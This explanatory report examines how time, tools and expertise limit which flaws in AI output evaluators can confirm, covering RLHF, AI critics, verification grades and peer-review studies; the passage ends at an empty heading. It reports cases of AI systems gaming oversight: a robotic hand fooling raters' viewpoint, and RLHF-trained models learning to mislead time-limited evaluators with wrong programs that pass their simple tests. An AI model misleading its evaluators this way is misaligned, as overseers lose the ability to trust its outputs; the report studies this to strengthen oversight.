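# How Time, Tools and Expertise Determine Which Flaws in AI Output Can Be Verified

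## What does it mean for an evaluator to verify a flaw?

An evaluator verifies a flaw in an AI system's output by establishing that an alleged flaw, such as a bug in a program or a false statement in an essay, is real. This matters to developers because they train AI systems partly on people's judgments of the systems' work, and those judgments cannot reliably reflect flaws that nobody can verify.

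### Training on human judgments

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns from a very large body of text. Its developer then puts it through post-training, which rewards the model for good outputs. For years the central method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) break into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, people rate a sample of the model's outputs, often by picking the better of two. Second, a separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Third, the developer adjusts the original model, which researchers call the policy, so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

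*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the method relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good output even when nobody could write a formula for one. They may not do so reliably, and the paper cites a review which found that most of the major publications on the method gave no figure for how far their raters agreed with each other.

Casper and colleagues model a piece of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where x is the output, H is the human and ε is random noise. No term in the formula represents the true quality of x, so a flaw in the output can affect y only through how the human judges the output. The reward model learns to predict y.

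Developers now use other sources of reward alongside human ratings. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how they can check answers in mathematics and coding automatically, for example against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, some have another model score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. People are still involved, though. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of its paid crowd workers. Shi, Christ and colleagues write more broadly in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) that oversight "bottoms out in human judgement", and that errors in that judgment end up in the trained system.

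### Why raters miss flaws

Raters can miss flaws because they are tired or bored. Casper and colleagues point out that companies often pay them per example, which encourages them to rush. Sometimes raters can't see what they need to judge. In their survey, Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people used flat images of a three-dimensional scene to judge a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it.

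People miss other flaws even when they can see the whole output. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the example of a large codebase, where anyone would find it hard to spot every bug. On a much smaller scale, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks that came with the task but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the final code 4 or 5 out of 5.

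The participants were mostly intermediate programmers in a laboratory, so their success rate is weak evidence about professional code reviewers. The confidence ratings seem to measure something more general and more problematic for training, because a rater who feels sure has no reason to check again.

Training also changes which flaws remain, because it penalises only the errors that raters notice, and those become rarer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that optimising for human approval therefore concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Raters' blind spots would matter less if the policy's errors were distributed at random.

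### Policy, critic and evaluator

The evaluator is the person or group whose judgment decides the reward, together with the time and tools they have. One way to help the evaluator find flaws is to provide a critic, an AI model that points out possible flaws in an output. Each claim it makes that a particular output has a particular flaw is a critique. In 2022, OpenAI tested critics on text summaries and found that they helped people notice more flaws.

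Suppose a policy writes a medical research report on a heart drug for older patients, and the report has five flaws:

- **A misquoted source.** A trial that the report cites found 12 per cent fewer strokes among patients on the drug. The report gives the figure as 21 per cent.
- **A bug in the analysis code.** The program counts patients twice if they changed hospital during the study.
- **An unsuitable statistical test.** The test treats repeated readings from one patient as though they came from different people.
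- **A missed drug interaction.** The report recommends the drug without noting that it reacts dangerously with another medicine that many of these patients take.
- **A gap in a mathematical argument.** An appendix sets out to prove that a new method of estimation is sound, and the proof skips a case.

In one cycle of training with a critic, the policy might produce the report and the critic might output a critique stating that the report gives 21 per cent where the cited trial gives 12. The evaluator opens the trial, finds the figure and sees that the critique is correct. The evaluator then lowers the report's rating, so the policy earns less reward. Over many such cycles, the policy misquotes less often.

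Suppose the evaluator cannot get the trial. The critique may well be true, but the rating should stay where it was. This is wasteful, but marking outputs down on the critic's word alone would be worse, because the critic would then be setting the reward, and critics make mistakes. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's experiment, concedes that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a sound critique of a poor one.

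Evaluators checking a claim can accept it when it is false or reject it when it is true. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts checking an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts rejected 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct assessments. Confirming a flaw therefore means establishing it to some stated level of confidence, and evaluators who apply different standards of proof will confirm different sets of flaws.

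### Finding, confirming and certifying

Discussions of oversight often use "verification" for three different acts. Finding a flaw means locating it without being told where it is. Confirming a flaw means establishing that a reported flaw is real. Certifying an output means establishing that it has no flaws. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on a separate task for each: writing a critique of an answer, judging whether a critique is valid and helpful, and judging whether an answer contains any flaws. Their case for critics depends on confirming a flaw being easier than finding one, and they write that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs".

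One of their test tasks, putting words in alphabetical order, shows how far the costs can diverge. Take a list of 1,000 words in which one neighbouring pair is the wrong way round, and allow two seconds to compare a pair:

| Act | What the evaluator has to do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Compare the one pair that the critique names | 2 seconds |
| Finding | Read down the list until the bad pair turns up, about 500 comparisons on average | 17 minutes |
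| Certifying | Compare all 999 pairs, then check that no word is missing or extra | Over 33 minutes |

A word list is easy to certify because the set of things to check is known and finite. Nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a medical report, so when an evaluator reads one twice and finds no flaws, that is only weak evidence that it has none. The passing checks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were similarly weak evidence.

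That experiment also bears on the difference between finding a flaw and confirming one. Participants readily identified the defects in two of the six tasks, where the agent's code failed the checks and a comment exposed the problem. But these were different defects from the silent ones, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from having the flaw pointed out.

Even fields that prize rigour tend to pay too little attention to certifying results. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) looks at claims that a piece of code is the best possible. To verify such a claim, an evaluator must confirm both that the solution exists and that no better one does. Anyone can test the solution, but ruling out every rival is much harder. The paper acknowledges that its own system had three independent layers of checking for its solutions, while 121 of its optimality results relied on a solver's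 unchecked output. It also describes certifying algorithms, which work for some well-defined problems. These return evidence along with an answer, so the user can check the answer without trusting the algorithm, and for certain problems that evidence can show that no better answer exists. No one has a comparable method for medical reports, so the evaluator has to confirm or reject one critique at a time.

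### The ceiling

Critics change what a policy has to do to earn reward. Under ordinary human feedback, in Saunders and colleagues' account, the policy has an incentive to give outputs in which people do not find flaws. With a critic in the loop, the incentive is to give outputs that attract no critique a person would judge valid. Writing A for an answer, C for a critique and E for the evaluator's verdict, training searches for an answer such that

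$$\exists A \;\; \forall C : \; E(A, C) = \text{not confirmed}$$

A critic can help people verify flaws they would not have found themselves. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that no human has yet discovered. People rating code on their own would never mark it down for that vulnerability, but a critic might describe it well enough for a person to check, and raters would from then on mark down code that has it.

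The formula requires only that the evaluator accept no critique of the answer, so an answer can satisfy it and still contain flaws that the evaluator cannot confirm. Training cannot reliably penalise these flaws. A better critic makes no difference, because the formula already covers every possible critique. The verification ceiling is the share of flaws, weighted by seriousness, that the evaluator can confirm within a given budget for each output.

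If a perfect critic listed all five flaws in the heart-drug report for a careful layperson with ten minutes and an internet connection, the layperson would confirm the misquotation. The other four critiques would also be true and well explained, but the layperson probably couldn't verify most of them.

The word "reliably" matters in that statement of the ceiling because training might also fix flaws that evaluators can't verify. A policy that loses reward for misquoting sources might become more careful in general, and its proofs might improve without anyone checking one. Bowkis and colleagues count training on tasks that people can judge, and relying on the good habits to carry over, among the leading hopes for work that people supervise badly. But nobody can directly measure whether the habits carried over, since that would require judging the outputs that people judge badly.

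### Verifiable by whom, with what, and for how much?

AI researchers commonly sort whole subjects into verifiable and non-verifiable domains. Mathematics and coding usually count as verifiable because a program can often check the answer. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the check in a non-verifiable domain is an approximate judgment of quality, so using it to select outputs raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any particular output is good. This division is sensible for choosing a training method.

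The distinction between verifiable and non-verifiable domains is much less useful to someone checking a particular output. Medical reports fall in a non-verifiable domain, yet anyone who can open a cited trial can confirm in about a minute that a report misquotes it. Mathematics counts as verifiable, but confirming a gap in a mathematical appendix could still take a mathematician a day. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) distinguishes between individual claims instead, which seems better. Some false claims are easy to expose because they conflict with arithmetic, a cited source or a formal specification. Exposing others takes essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer.

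The clarity of a task's criteria is a poor guide to how hard its output is to check. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts agree, to fuzzy, where experts may disagree. But they note that some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say exactly how. At the other extreme, humans may be unable to follow some arguments at all. Saunders and colleagues accept that for some questions no easier check exists. They give the example of how to solve climate change. Assessing an answer raises hard economic questions, and assessing the answers to those may require climate forecasts.

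Whether an evaluator can verify a flaw also depends on the evaluator and the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from earlier work that had been optimistic about simple oversight methods, and found that the human evaluators probably owed part of their success to knowing things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Even if evaluators can confirm a flaw in one experiment, different evaluators, or the same people checking a stronger model, might not be able to.

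A more useful measure is the least time, money and outside help that a given evaluator needs to confirm a given flaw. In the heart-drug report, this varies from flaw to flaw, and for each flaw it also depends on the evaluator. A hospital pharmacist might recognise the drug interaction immediately but make no progress on the appendix, while a mathematician who spotted the gap there in minutes could need the pharmacist's help to determine whether the two medicines are safe together.

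## How can flaws be graded by what it takes to confirm them?

Flaws fall into seven rough grades according to what it takes to confirm them. The grades don't count the effort of finding a flaw, because in each case a critic has already pointed it out.

### Seven grades

| What it takes to confirm the flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A glance | A table of age groups in which the percentages add up to 130 |
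| Minutes or hours of reading | A trial result given as 21 per cent when the trial found 12 |
| Running a tool | A program that counts some patients twice |
| A specialist | A statistical test that treats repeated readings from one patient as independent |
| Several specialists | A mistaken treatment plan in an area where competent doctors disagree |
| Waiting for events | A false prediction that a new drug will reduce deaths over five years |
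| More than anyone would pay | A claim that a drug never causes a certain side effect, when one patient in a million gets it |

The table includes three of the five flaws in the heart-drug report: the misquotation, the bug and the unsuitable test. Confirming the missed drug interaction probably takes a specialist, although reading is enough if the official prescribing information lists the two medicines together. If nobody had documented the interaction yet, doctors might have to wait until enough patients had taken both. One mathematician can confirm the gap in the proof if the proof is short. A long proof could take several, because a mathematician who thinks a step fails may have overlooked why it holds.

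The side effect in the last row is impractical to confirm. A trial would need about three million patients to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one case, and one case would not show that the drug had caused it.

There is some evidence that real flaws differ in what it takes to confirm them. *One note in three* (2026) examines medical notes written by three AI systems that doctors already use. A panel checked alleged errors in the notes and most often verified the kinds that a sceptic can settle by looking at the text, such as a wrong dose or an invented fact. It verified only 6.1 per cent of alleged omissions. Omissions, misplaced text and plans recorded as already carried out all had verification rates between a seventh and a fifth of that for the best-verified kind.

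The difficulty of confirming a flaw may not explain all of that difference, since more of the alleged omissions could have been false alarms. But omissions are harder to confirm because there is nothing on the page to look at. The evaluator has to know what should have been there, as with the missed drug interaction.

Waiting is unlike the other requirements because money and skill do little to shorten it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) contrasts a compiler error, which appears in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, whose success or failure takes years to become clear. Experts can guess at an outcome early, and a trial can measure blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes, but the evaluator's conclusion is then less certain.

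Even the outcome may not show whether a forecast was good. If a model gives a share price a 70 per cent chance of rising and the price falls, the forecast may still have been good, and it would take many such forecasts to tell. A long delay also makes feedback almost useless for training, because a developer that waited five years to lower a rating would be correcting a model it had probably stopped using.

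### Time, tools and expertise as substitutes

Time, tools and expertise can partly replace one another, so the table is not a strict ranking. For example, a programmer can confirm that the program counts patients twice by reading the code. Someone who cannot program could run it on an invented data set containing one patient who visited two hospitals, and see that it reports two patients. A pharmacist may know the drug interaction by heart, while a layperson might need two hours with a search engine to confirm it. A layperson could even confirm that the statistical test is unsuitable after enough evenings with a textbook.

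Substitution has limits, which Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build into a model of a person checking an AI system's argument. With some letters changed, the chance that the person carries out a check correctly is

$$P = g(t, k)\, e^{-\ell / r(k)}$$

Here *t* is the effort spent on the check, *k* is the person's expertise and the tools available, and *ℓ* is the cognitive load, or how much the person must read and keep in mind. The function *g* lies between 0 and 1 and tends to rise with both effort and expertise, so more of one can make up for less of the other. The function *r* tends to rise with expertise, which makes a given load easier to handle.

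Effort affects *P*, the probability that the person carries out a check correctly, only through *g*, which cannot exceed 1. So however long the person works, *P* cannot exceed $e^{-\ell/r(k)}$. For *P* to reach 90 per cent, the load $\ell$ must be no more than about a tenth of *r*(*k*). If the load is higher, extra hours won't be enough, and the person needs more expertise, better tools or a smaller check.

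Smaller checks can help a good deal in this model. In one of the paper's examples, five small random checks of the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) meet the paper's targets for error, while multiplying the matrices out with the same total effort does not. However, Zhang and colleagues assumed the cognitive loads in that example and call their formula illustrative. The paper's simulations involved no people, so they cannot show how much expertise an extra hour can replace.

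The model also combines expertise and tools into one number, which implies that evaluators can be ranked from weakest to strongest. The pharmacist and the mathematician checking the heart-drug report cannot be ranked this way because each is better at confirming a different flaw. A grade therefore has to apply to a specific flaw and a specific evaluator.

### The ceiling as a curve

Let *c*(*f*, *e*) be the least cost at which evaluator *e* can confirm flaw *f* to a stated level of confidence. If the evaluator cannot confirm the flaw at all, the cost is infinite. Let *s*(*f*) be a weight for how serious the flaw is. For a given evaluator and a budget *B*, the share of flaws that the evaluator can confirm, weighted by seriousness, is

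$$V(B) = \frac{\sum_{f:\, c(f,e) \le B} s(f)}{\sum_{f} s(f)}$$

This turns the verification ceiling into a curve, *V*(*B*), which never falls as the budget *B* grows and jumps whenever *B* becomes large enough to confirm another flaw. The curve stays below 100 per cent if some flaws cannot be confirmed with any budget.

The symbols *c*(*f*, *e*) and *V*(*B*) are new to this report, but similar measures have been published. The closest to *V*(*B*) is Catalini and colleagues' human measurability, the share of tasks that can be verified within a given budget. It counts whole tasks instead of flaws and weights them equally.

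*PA-User* (2026), which simulates people reading AI-generated content, has an equivalent of the condition that *c* must not exceed *B*. Each simulated reader has a budget of effort. Checking a harder item uses more of it, and a reader cannot check an item that needs more effort than they have left. But the simulation calculates difficulty from features of the text, such as how much sentence length varies, so an item is equally difficult for every reader.

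*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) instead scores verifiability from 0 to 1, according to how far a computer can check an output automatically. Standard written reports score low. That score is a reasonable description of the task, but like the division into verifiable and non-verifiable domains, it doesn't show how much the flaws within one output differ in verifiability.

### A worked example

Suppose two people check the heart-drug report. One is a generalist with a search engine, who costs $40 an hour. The other is a medical statistician with the analysis code and the patient data, who costs $160 an hour. The figures in this example are invented.

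| Flaw | Weight | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquoted source | 20 | 15 minutes, $10 | 6 minutes, $16 |
| Bug in the analysis code | 15 | Out of reach | 1.5 hours, $240 |
| Unsuitable statistical test | 15 | 15 hours, $600 | 15 minutes, $40 |
| Missed drug interaction | 40 | 2 hours, $80 | 1 hour, $160 |
| Gap in the proof | 10 | Out of reach | 12 hours, $1,920 |

The weights add up to 100, so *V*(*B*) is the sum of the weights of the flaws that cost no more than *B*:

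| Budget | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 60% | 35% |
| $250 | 60% | 90% |
| $2,000 | 75% | 100% |

The specialist is faster on every flaw, but the generalist can confirm more with $100 because the drug interaction has the largest weight and the generalist can look it up for $80. If each flaw went to whichever person could confirm it more cheaply, the ceiling at $100 would be 75 per cent, higher than either person reaches alone.

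The result depends on the weights, which are a matter of judgment. If the drug interaction had a weight of 10 instead of 40, the specialist would lead at $100, by 50 per cent to 43. The result also depends on what each person has been given. The generalist cannot confirm the bug, partly because they lack the code and data, and might be able to confirm it with both.

*V*(*B*) compares the cost of confirming each flaw separately with the whole budget. With $250, the specialist can afford to confirm any one of four flaws, but confirming all four would cost $456. If the $250 had to cover the whole report, the specialist could confirm at most 75 per cent of the flaws by weight, by leaving out the bug and the proof.

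### How sure is sure enough?

The definition of *c*(*f*, *e*) includes a level of confidence because a hurried evaluator can mistakenly confirm a flaw that isn't there. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, described a plausible security report in a talk covered by LWN, a free-software news site. The report included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugging tool, but the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl and the debugging output was fake.

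In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg writes that each report took up three or four people, perhaps for half an hour and sometimes for as long as three hours each, which comes to between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. By early July 2025, only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had proved genuine, so the team was spending roughly 30 to 240 person-hours for every real vulnerability.

Suppose the team received 1,000 reports, of which 50 were genuine, and gave each a quick check that accepts 90 per cent of genuine reports and 10 per cent of false ones. The team would confirm 45 real vulnerabilities and 95 false ones, so most of the flaws it confirmed would not exist. If half the reports had been genuine, 90 per cent of the confirmed flaws would have been real. How strongly a passed check supports a report therefore depends on how often the critic is right, and the same flaw takes more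 work to confirm when an unreliable critic reports it.

The team could confirm fewer false reports by accepting only those that passed three independent checks. It would then confirm about one imaginary vulnerability and 36 of the 50 real ones, whereas a single check would confirm 45 of the real ones. Zhang and colleagues analyse this trade-off in general. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

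Higher confidence need not take much more time. In the example, each further check lets through a tenth as many false reports as the one before. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a similar relationship, in which checking time grows in proportion to the logarithm of the inverse of the error rate the evaluator tolerates, and traces it to work on search theory from 1957. Cutting the error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent then takes as much extra time as cutting it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. This is probably optimistic when the same person does every check, because someone who misreads a proof once may well misread it the same way again.

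Real flaws also take time to confirm, so better critics do not eliminate the work. In May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as writing that reports to curl had become far better and were typically long and detailed. They were also arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and Stenberg described unprecedented pressure on the team.

An evaluator may also have to confirm how serious a flaw is, which can fall into a different grade from confirming that it exists. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that checks mathematical solutions by proposing errors and then separately judging whether each one is not real, minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. In the heart-drug report, a statistician could see in minutes that the test is unsuitable, but would have to run the right test on the data to find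 out whether it changes the conclusion.

### Measuring a grade

Researchers could measure a flaw's grade directly by giving a true critique of it to a group of similar evaluators with the same tools and recording how long each took to reach a verdict. They would also need to mix in false critiques, since otherwise an evaluator who agreed with everything would get a perfect score. The flaw's grade for that kind of evaluator might then be the time by which 80 per cent of them had confirmed it, provided they rarely confirmed the false critiques.

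The average time among evaluators who succeed can make a very hard flaw look easy to confirm. If two out of ten evaluators confirm the gap in a proof within ten minutes and the other eight give up after four hours, that average is at most ten minutes. A better measure is the share of all evaluators who confirm the flaw within a given time, counting those who give up as failures. Each new measurement of a particular flaw also needs a new evaluator, because anyone who has already confirmed it knows the answer.

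Measuring how often evaluators confirm false critiques takes many trials. *Counting the Bandages* puts the number of trials needed to certify an error rate at roughly three divided by that rate. To show that a group wrongly confirms fewer than 5 per cent of false critiques, researchers would therefore need to test it on about 60 of them, and the group would have to make no mistakes.

Researchers also have to know which critiques are true. They can ensure this by planting the flaws themselves, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to confirm than those AI systems produce naturally. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of AI-written mathematical proofs for testing automatic checkers, avoids planted errors for a similar reason.

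Existing sets of annotated errors mostly record that an error exists but not what it took to confirm it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most varied, with questions and long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the artificial language Lojban. Experts either validated each answer or identified specific errors in its reasoning. These error annotations can supply true critiques for a timing experiment, but they do not show whether a layperson could have confirmed an error in a minute or would have needed a specialist.

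Recchia and colleagues also tested leading AI models and found that their ability to criticise the answers varied. They suggest that models which do badly on a particular set could judge more capable ones. Researchers could use the same setup to study how flaws can be graded, by recording which annotated errors a weaker judge confirms and how much work each takes.

Annotating 200 solutions for *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes for each of the 1,860 steps. That total includes three rounds of review, and the annotators had to judge every step, so dividing it by the number of errors would greatly overstate the time needed to confirm one.

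Nie and colleagues found that an AI model checking research-level mathematics was better at judging one proposed error at a time than at judging whole solutions. It scored 0.90 on proposed errors and 0.68 on whole solutions, on a scale of how well it told good from bad, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*JuICE* (2026), a set of cultural and linguistic errors in AI answers, comes closer to providing the data for *V*(*B*). Its annotators record each error's type, an explanation and a level of seriousness, which could supply the weights. A second native speaker then checks every error the first one marked. Timing this confirmation step would take very little extra work and give a rough estimate of *c*(*f*, *e*). It would be somewhat low, because the second speaker has already read the answer to look for errors independently.

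## How much more can evaluators confirm when they are given more time?

More time helps evaluators mostly with flaws they already know how to check, such as a figure misquoted from a long source. The evidence is patchy because most experiments set one time limit for everybody or let people decide how long to take. Nearly all the experiments also ask people to find flaws before confirming them, so the results probably understate what the same people could confirm if a critic told them where to look.

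### Training against a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch when they have little time. They used two tasks for which they already knew whether the model's answers were correct. In the first, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the second, another small model wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. Each problem came with an average of 34 unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right output for a particular input.

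For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming task, ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes per program, and could run it and write their own tests. The reading task paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the programming task paid up to $9 for a correct verdict and as little as $1 for a wrong one. Evaluators who used all their time could earn more than $50 an hour by answering correctly, so low pay probably doesn't explain their mistakes.

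During training, Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes for human judgment instead of having evaluators rate outputs. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they first observed evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded the policy whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward's correlation with individual evaluators' judgments was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

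Training barely increased the share of outputs that were correct, but the share that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table gives percentages before and after training. Its last column shows the rate of false positives, which are wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
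| Reading, general preferences | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The evaluators kept trying after the model was trained. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after training. In programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Error rates rose for between 71 and 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the row of results, so a few gullible people were not responsible for the increase. However, the programming result rests on only ten people and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

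Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators into relying on tests. Ten minutes is enough to write a few simple tests, but training had rewarded the model for passing such tests, so ten minutes of testing became less likely to expose a wrong program.

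The experiment cannot show how much more time would have helped, because everyone doing a task had the same limit. It probably would have helped, since people without a time limit had established the right answers in both tasks, which means people could confirm every error. At a typical 240 words a minute, the passage takes about 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had time to read only a fifth of it. But a policy trained against evaluators with more time might learn to mislead them too. Wen and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward to actual correctness, which left the models with errors that misled people far less often.

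### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that bugs might explain much of the reading result. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy received only the beginning of the passage. They had another AI model check this beginning, and it judged that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the text was not enough to determine the answer. In those cases the policy could do little except guess and sound convincing, and without the passage the reward model could not distinguish a convincing guess from a correct answer.

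Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading set-up based on general preferences, one of the original two, with the full passage and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had slipped from about 52 to about 50. Part of the change came from the newer model and a prompt to reason step by step. When they kept both but cut the passages short again, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected training would still raise the false positive rate.

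Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time cannot check long articles. This argument has some merit. If a rater doesn't have time to confirm a misquotation, it affects the rating no more than if the rater had no source at all. But the evaluators with three minutes did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than a hurried person would have had. The verdicts behind the first reward model also came from people whom earlier researchers had told to do their best without a time limit.

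The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems accounted for most of the effect. It is reasonable to conclude that training against a fixed amount of checking can make that checking less effective, but not to rely on the size of the effect Wen and colleagues measured.

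### Studies that vary or record time

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), an experiment with nearly 400 participants, varied how much time people had and when they could use a language model. Those with enough time were better at judging whether material was relevant and trustworthy, and what position it took. The effect was clear but modest, with time accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in overall scores not explained by the other factors (calculated from the published statistics). Even with enough time and no AI, people scored only 44.3 per cent on trustworthiness. Those with enough time and continuous access to the model scored 34.0 per cent, although the paper advises caution about a difference of that size.

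*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The lost hours are a plausible cause, since the examiners' greater experience should have improved their work, but promotion could also have changed their incentives.

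Time pressure also affects how much people rely on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, time pressure sharply reduced participants' performance when they worked alone, but reduced it less when they had AI advice. Participants under pressure also gave the AI's suggestions more weight, which helps only when the suggestions are right.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct advice. They chose how long to deliberate, so perhaps the hard cases simply took longer. If the association is causal, an evaluator who spends longer on a critic's claims might confirm fewer false ones but also fewer true ones. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first answer for the AI's.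 More time doesn't seem to push people consistently towards or away from trusting an AI.

Differences in time can also confound experiments that aren't about time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts took longer with every form of assistance, and also when they were offered a bonus. If assisted raters in such a study do better, some of the improvement may come from the extra time. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) has the reverse problem because it measured accuracy per minute. Its participants took 17.4 minutes on average to evaluate passages if they had to engage with the task before a chatbot became available, and 22.2 minutes with an ordinary chatbot. The first group scored higher per minute, but if both groups had been equally accurate, it would still have scored 28 per cent higher because it finished sooner.

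### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Some of the largest tests of slower checking come from medical journals. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited 609 *BMJ* reviewers and sent them up to three papers each over several months. Each paper described a randomised trial and contained nine major and five minor errors that the researchers had planted. The reviewers had three weeks for each paper and knew the papers were part of a study.

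*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in each of three papers. Each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, so these averages are fairly precise. The reviewers had not rushed, taking nearly two hours on average according to the review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

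After the first paper, one group attended a day of training and another received materials to study at home. On the second paper, these groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, against 2.13 in the untrained group. This was about 40 to 50 per cent more, yet training had no significant effect on how long reviewers took (117 minutes with training and 109 without). Knowing what to look for seems to have mattered more than the extra eight minutes. Six months later, the difference in errors found was no longer significant. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones without finding fewer errors, although the third paper may have been easier.

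These figures understate what the reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, the medical researcher Trisha Greenhalgh recalled reviewing a paper for the *BMJ* without knowing that the journal's editor had planted eight errors in it. She told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. None of the roughly 300 reviewers in that experiment reported more than five errors. Some of them may also have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper, and Schroter's team acknowledged that this could have happened in their trial too.

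Stopping early makes sense for a reviewer who only has to recommend rejection. In Schroter's trial, 76 per cent of untrained reviewers correctly recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had reported only about two of its nine major errors. Stopping early is a bigger problem in training. If a rater gives an output the lowest possible rating after finding three flaws, fixing a fourth does not increase the policy's reward.

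Early stopping is unlikely to explain all the misses, though. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no reason to stop looking, yet fewer than 40 per cent of them identified biased randomisation, the error that reviewers caught most often. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several other trials with planted errors, nobody found every error and some reviewers found none. An NHS summary, *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95 per cent of the 39 discrepancies in a trial report, finding about two each on average.

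Two hours may be too short to review a paper with 14 planted errors. *Being critical and constructive*, a guide for reviewers, cites one study that associated spending four hours or more with better reviews, and another that found no improvement after three. Neither finding shows what would happen if an editor told someone who would have spent two hours on a review to spend four, because conscientious reviewers may both take longer and write better reviews.

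### Why extra hours stop helping

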